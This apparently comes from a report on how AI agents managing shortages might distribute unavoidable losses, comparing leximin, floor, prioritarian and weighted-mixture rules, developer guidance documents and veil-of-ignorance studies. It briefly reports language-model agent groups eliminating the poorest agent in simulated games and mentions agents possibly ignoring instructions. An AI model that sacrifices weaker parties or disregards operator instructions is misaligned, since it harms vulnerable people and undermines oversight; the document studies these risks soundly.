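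The formula compares the number of survivors first and uses exploitation only to break ties. Exploitation is 1 if the game eliminates an agent because of its rank when the survivors could have met the target, and 0 otherwise. When the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10, an equilibrium in which everyone survives scores (3, 0), and one in which the poorest agent is sacrificed scores (2, −1).

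The simulated agents also make mistakes. At each decision, an agent has a 10% chance of paying a random amount instead of following the reference. Chen subtracts the percentage of simulated agents eliminated from the percentage eliminated in the language models' games and calls the result the Institutional Alignment Gap.

Comparing rules by this gap can be misleading. The simulated groups lose 79% of their agents when the game eliminates someone at random after a failed round, but only 4% when it eliminates the poorest. GPT-4.1 mini's groups lost 13% and 16% under those two rules, which gives gaps of −65 and +12. The gaps differ by 77 points even though the actual eliminations differ by only 3. Chen treats the raw eliminations as the main evidence, and an operator choosing between rules should do the same.

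The formula is a sufficientarian principle that counts how many agents survive. Its ban on exploitation is weaker than a side constraint, because the formula would accept exploitation that saved one more agent. The formula also counts agents rather than people, so shutting down a redundant agent would lower the count by one even if no household noticed.

The formula doesn't determine who should lose when a loss is unavoidable. None of the four household plans eliminates anybody, so all four score (3, 0). If one of X, Y and Z must be eliminated, eliminating any of them scores (2, 0). Even in a successful game, where the agents hold 12 units and pay 10, the score is the same whether one agent keeps the remaining two units or two agents keep one each.

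A designer could fill the gap by adding a third number, a score for how well the survivors fare. Any of the four principles could supply this score, but the score would have that principle's weaknesses. A count of survivors would add nothing. Under the other three principles, X, the poorest party, would be removed whenever exactly one party had to go, so a designer who objects to that must add a rule about drawing lots.

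### A guaranteed floor and then the highest total

Most student groups in the veil-of-ignorance experiment, and many groups of AI agents, preferred to guarantee a minimum and then maximise the average. For the households, the choice under this principle moves from Plan 1 to Plan 2 to Plan 4 as the minimum rises from 5 to 10. No plan guarantees more than 10.

*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) describes a version that also works when no plan meets the floor. This version follows maximin until the worst-off party is above the floor, then maximises the total. With a floor of 12, it selects Plan 4.

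This version has a serious flaw for agents. Suppose the floor is 5 and a fourth household, D, stays at 1 under every plan. No plan can meet the floor, so the rule falls back on maximin, and all four plans tie at 1. If leximin breaks the tie, the agents choose Plan 4. Without D they would have chosen Plan 1, so C loses 26 units because D is included, even though D gains nothing.

The flaw disappears if the agents first minimise the total shortfall below the floor and then maximise total wellbeing. D's shortfall is 4 under every plan, so it does not affect the choice. Plans 1, 2 and 4 tie on shortfall, and Plan 1 has the highest total wellbeing, so the agents select it. Without D, this rule makes the same choice as the simple floor rule whenever some plan meets the floor, and it selects Plan 4 when the floor is 12.

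Under both versions, the choice of plan can still change abruptly at the floor. If Plan 1 left A at 4.9 instead of 5, a floor of 5 would select Plan 2 and leave C 8 units worse off. A measurement error of 0.1 could therefore have a large effect, though it would at least protect the worst-off household.

### A stated range for η

A prioritarian reference could give a range for η instead of one value, so that agents refer a choice to a person only when the best plan depends on which value in the range they use.

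| Range of η | Plans that are best somewhere in it | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1.5 | Plan 2 | Carry it out |
| 0.25 to 1 | Plans 1 and 2 | Refer the choice |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Plans 2 and 4 | Refer the choice |

There may be no time to refer the choice during a power cut, so the reference also needs a default. One way to choose it is to compare how bad each mistake would be. Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent expresses this in units of wellbeing. It is the level of wellbeing that would be exactly as good as the plan if every household had it.

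| | η = 0.25 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 23.6 | 16.1 |
| Plan 2 | 23.3 | 18.7 |

Choosing Plan 2 is worse by 0.3 units per household if the right value is 0.25, whereas choosing Plan 1 is worse by 2.6 units if the right value is 1. Agents that cannot reach anyone in time should therefore carry out Plan 2.

A range also lets evaluators score agents more fairly. With a range of 0.25 to 1, an evaluator would fault a group for choosing Plan 3 or Plan 4, but not either of the other two. But a wide range excludes little. An operator who wanted to avoid criticism could set it from 0 to 10, and then only Plan 3 would count as wrong.

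### Priority that depends on how bad things are

In normal times, doctors often treat the sickest patients first, but crisis guidelines for disasters tell them to prioritize those most likely to survive. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, floodwater cut off Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans and the power failed. Staff first evacuated patients who could walk, and evacuated the critically ill last. Echenique and colleagues look for a consistent principle behind such changes, one that gives less priority to the worst-off as the whole population's welfare falls.

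Simply switching between two principles can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a ventilator doubles a patient's chance of survival, and two patients have chances of 10% and 50% without it. Utilitarian doctors give the only ventilator to the stronger patient, which raises the average chance to 55%. Maximin doctors give it to the weaker one, which raises the lowest chance to 20%.

Now suppose the hospital applies utilitarianism when welfare is below 40% and maximin otherwise, and measures welfare by whichever principle it is applying. If the doctors apply utilitarianism, welfare is 55%, so they should have applied maximin. If they apply maximin, welfare is 20%, so they should have applied utilitarianism.

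Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the level of welfare that sets the priority to equal the level that results from applying it. In their simplest example, welfare *v* lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies

*v* = (1 − *v*) × average + *v* × lowest

As *v* rises from 0 to 1, the weight shifts from the average to the worst-off. Solving for *v* gives average/(1 + average − lowest). This is 0.38 if the stronger patient gets the ventilator and 0.30 if the weaker one does, so the stronger patient gets it.

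Suppose the hospital has many patients and ventilators for half of them, with the same survival chances as before. Under the rule, the hospital treats the weaker patients first as long as they make up less than about 19% of the total. Above that share, it treats the stronger patients first.

To apply the rule to the households, the agents have to decide what counts as full wellbeing. If they set it at 80, the rule narrowly favours Plan 2, but if they set it above 84, it favours Plan 1. The rule also switches to Plan 1 if full wellbeing stays at 80 but a deeper shortage halves every number in the table. A then loses its priority when it is closest to having nothing, and ends up with 2.5 instead of 4.5.

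The hospital cases are weaker support for this than they seem. If there are too few ventilators for all the weakest patients, some of them will stay at 10% whatever the doctors do. A rule with fixed weights on the average and the lowest chance would then also favour the stronger patients, because only the average can change. The doctors may therefore have kept the same priorities and chosen differently because their options were worse.

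Governments have sometimes moved in the opposite direction. When Indonesia's economy shrank by over 13% in the Asian financial crisis, its government responded with scholarships for the poorest students. Echenique and colleagues also describe such rules, where priority strengthens as welfare falls. The maximin version of the floor rule is an extreme case. The prioritarian formula with a fixed η lies between the two directions, since halving every household's level doesn't change how it ranks the plans.

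For losses like those in the shortage, the fact that A's neighbours are also doing badly seems to be no good reason to weaken A's claim. A designer who still wants a crisis rule should have it calculate how bad things are from the outcomes themselves, as Echenique and colleagues' rule does, so that an operator cannot declare a crisis to protect C.

### Weighted mixtures

Another option is to add several principles together. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this in software that plans a self-driving car's path. The software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. If possible, the software excludes paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. It then calculates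 a cost for each remaining path from four terms:

- the average risk to all road users
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of 1 or more
- a deduction for risks to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule

The first term is utilitarian, the second egalitarian and the third a form of maximin. Each has a weight, and the deduction has the same weight as the average risk. In ordinary driving, the software adds penalties for discomfort and travel time. The car follows the path with the lowest total and plans again a moment later.

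Geisslinger and colleagues tested the software in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with equal weights, leaving out responsibility. They compared it with a selfish version that considered only risks to the car's passengers. The highest risks to other road users were lower with the ethical version, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, and the highest risks to passengers were similar. The two versions differed less consistently in the harm caused by simulated accidents, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of accidents.

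But equal weights can produce a bad choice. Suppose a collision would harm each of two people equally. On one path, both face a risk of 0.3. On another, the first person faces 0.3 and the second only 0.1. The second path is better for one person and worse for nobody. But its average risk is 0.2 and the difference between the two people's risks is also 0.2, for a total of 0.4, while the first path's total is 0.3. The worst possible harm is the same on both, so the car takes the first path. This is called levelling down, and with two people it happens whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk.

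The deduction for responsibility also needs care. Geisslinger and colleagues intend it to give less weight to a responsible person's risk without making that risk desirable. But their formula divides the total risk by the number of road users, and not the deduction. With two road users, putting anyone more than 50% responsible in greater danger would therefore make a path score better. Dividing the deduction by the same number would fix this.

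A simpler mixture avoids both problems. The agents managing the shortage could score each plan by a weighted average of the households' mean level and their lowest level. They would choose Plan 1 if the lowest level had less than 25% of the weight, Plan 2 between 25% and 85%, and Plan 4 above that. The wide middle range is attractive, but D would also be a problem for this rule. If D were stuck at 1, the lowest level would be the same under every plan, and the agents would choose Plan 1 regardless of the weight on the lowest level.

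Developers can also train agents on a mixture. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used the first three cost terms to train a driving agent in simulations based on recorded traffic. The agent learned to drive efficiently while keeping its expected ethical cost below a limit. This shows that a reference can shape behaviour during training, but the agent then also learns any mistake in how the terms are weighted.

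Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend particular weights. They say the weights should come from a social consensus, but they also want to give users a choice. These aims conflict because a passenger who sets the weights also decides how much risk strangers should bear, and the evidence they cite suggests that passengers have an incentive to prefer cars that protect them whatever the harm to others.

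### What AI developers' documents say about distributing harm

If language model developers had already chosen a principle, operators might inherit it. Two of the largest developers publish documents on how their models should behave.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) lists factors for Claude to consider when an action might cause harm. They include how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, how vulnerable they are, and whether Claude causes the harm directly. These factors don't settle which household plan the agents should choose. Only Plan 3 harms a single household, so the number affected favours that plan. Plan 1 has the smallest maximum loss to any household. Plan 4 best protects A, which is probably the most vulnerable. Directness makes no difference, because the agents would carry out any of the plans themselves.

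The constitution also lists values that may conflict, including equal treatment, individual wellbeing and protection of vulnerable groups, "in no particular order". It therefore doesn't imply any of the four principles. This is deliberate, since Anthropic cares less about Claude's ethical theorising than about its skill in real situations. Anthropic supplements Claude's judgement with a few hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack, but these don't rank the people who might bear an unavoidable loss.

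Judgement may work well for a single assistant deciding whether to answer a question, but it is less suitable as a reference for a group. Two agents could weigh the same factors differently while both following the document, and an evaluator would have no basis for calling either one wrong.

Anthropic suggests that Claude treat a response as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the same message, because many people send it similar ones. Agents managing shortages could likewise ask which rule would work best across all the shortages they are likely to face.

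Anthropic also tells Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic, but otherwise not to favour the company's interests. This may be sensible for a company's own product. In a reference for distributing losses, however, it would make the developer one of the parties whose losses are weighed, so designers should state openly whose losses count.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instead says its models should reduce harm from misunderstandings and mistakes by following the "chain of command", asking questions when they are unsure, limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty. The chain of command determines whose instructions apply (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI, 2026).

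This guidance could prevent some losses, since an agent that asked before cutting off A's power might learn about the oxygen machine. But deciding whose instructions apply is different from deciding whose wellbeing matters most. The chain of command would give agents a reason to follow leximin if an operator told them to, but it would not supply a principle if the operator gave none.

### What people choose for an AI assistant

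Someone else therefore has to choose the principle, and one option is to ask the public. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees for money in a group of four, with help from an AI assistant. Some fields had many more trees than others. The other three players were computer programs, although most participants believed they were human.

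Each participant chose a principle for the assistant, either to help the players in the poorest fields or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the richest fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance. The table shows how the veil changed the odds of choosing to help the worst-off.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds with the veil, relative to without it |
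|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played a real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | The principles were called "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

The first figure is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect.

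People also tended to stand by a choice to help the worst-off if they had made it behind the veil. In the second study, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a new position and asked what they would choose next time. Among participants who had first chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose from it, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Only 29% of those who had chosen the highest total behind the veil kept to it when they stood to lose from it.

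Participants often cited fairness to explain their choices. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This counts against the idea that people protect the worst-off only because they fear ending up in that position. But participants gave their explanations after the round, so some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons.

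The fifth study suggests that wording matters, because the veil had no clear effect when participants saw charts of the results without descriptions of the principles in words. But the study had only 235 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect. Wording alone also cannot explain the earlier results, because people with and without the veil read the same descriptions.

These findings support giving some priority to the worst-off, but they don't show how much. Weidinger and colleagues call the first principle prioritarian, but they define it as maximising the lowest outcome, which is closer to maximin. Someone who would accept Plan 2 and someone who would insist on Plan 4 might both have chosen this principle over maximising the total. The studies did not include a guaranteed floor, which the student groups favoured and which Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing. The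 studies were also about how to share an assistant's help, so nobody had to lose anything they already had.

### Who should decide

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that AI systems become subject to principles of justice when they are part of a society's major institutions. Systems that decide who gets welfare, housing or credit can shape a person's whole life. Developers must therefore justify such systems with reasons that citizens with different moral views could accept, rather than by their own private goals. They should also test the systems and explain them in non-technical language.

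Gabriel extends part of this argument to other powerful technologies. If a technology affects people enough, they should have a chance to influence decisions about it, because otherwise they give up too much control to private companies. Critics might reply that this would leave companies too little room to experiment. Gabriel answers that rules against interference protect freedom. That answer is convincing for unavoidable losses, since the households cannot opt out of a shortage.

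Gabriel also proposes the demanding principle that these systems should make the worst-off as well off as any alternative design could. If this applied to each shortage separately, only Plan 4 would pass. But he is writing about systems that form part of lasting social practices, so a design that sometimes chose Plan 2 could pass if A did better under it over many years than under any other design.

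Letting the affected people choose does not mean letting them vote on each plan. If the three households voted in their own interests, Plan 3 would beat Plans 2 and 4 by two votes to one and tie with Plan 1. A would risk falling to 2 because B and C outnumber it. The households also cannot choose separate principles for their own agents, because a loss that one avoids may fall on another.

Ideally, the households, or a regulator acting for them, would choose a general rule before anyone knows who will be worst off in the next shortage. This resembles the veil of ignorance but is less complete. C is rich and can expect to stay rich, so it has a reason to argue for a low η. A regulator consulting the public would have to account for that, for instance by asking people to choose for a town where they do not live.

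Institutions can also choose badly, and some losses affect more than one institution. If A's supplier adopted leximin and C's supplier adopted the utilitarian principle, agents sharing one power line would still need a common rule. In such cases, developers can help by building agents that accept any clearly stated principle and by showing the institutions how each principle would distribute the losses. Developers should also supply a cautious default for operators who never choose one.

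### Tests for a proposed reference

A designer can test some properties of a reference on paper:

- It ranks the options even when all of them harm someone. Chen's formula fails because the four household plans tie.
- It never favours a loss that helps nobody, as the vehicle planner can with equal weights.
- Applying it does not undermine the reason for applying it. The hospital's simple switch fails this test.
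- Parties who fare the same under every option don't affect the choice. D should not determine how much C loses.
- Small errors in measurement rarely redirect large losses. Every rule has some tipping points, but designers can look for the ones that realistic errors would reach.
- It states whether agents should draw lots when one party must lose everything.
- It applies to the combined result of the agents' decisions, because agents that follow a principle separately can fail by that same principle together.

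The second and fourth tests separate most of the candidates.

| Rule | Can favour a loss that helps nobody | Unaffected parties can change its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin up to a floor, then the highest total | No | Yes |
| Smallest shortfall below a floor, then the highest total | No | No |
| Prioritarian with a fixed η | No | No |
| Priority that weakens in a crisis | No | Yes |
| Average mixed with the lowest level | No | Yes |
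| Vehicle planner with equal weights | Yes | Yes |

The shortfall rule and the prioritarian rule both pass. The shortfall rule has the advantage where a floor marks a real threshold, such as the voltage an oxygen machine needs, but its abruptness is harder to justify elsewhere.

Other tests require running the agents. Chen proposes testing each rule with the models, resources and targets that an operator plans to use. The operator approves a rule only if the rates of total failure and exploitation stay below preset limits and enough agents survive on average. The operator must repeat the trials after any change to the model, the prompt or the rule. The same procedure would work for a distributive reference if the operator also measured how far each household's losses differed from the losses the reference recommends.

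Chen also recommends an alert if the same kind of agent keeps being eliminated. For the households, the operator could check who has borne the losses over the past year. If A has repeatedly lost the most, the agents may be misreading its level, ignoring their instructions or following a reference that gives A too little weight. The operator can distinguish between these explanations by recalculating each decision from corrected records.
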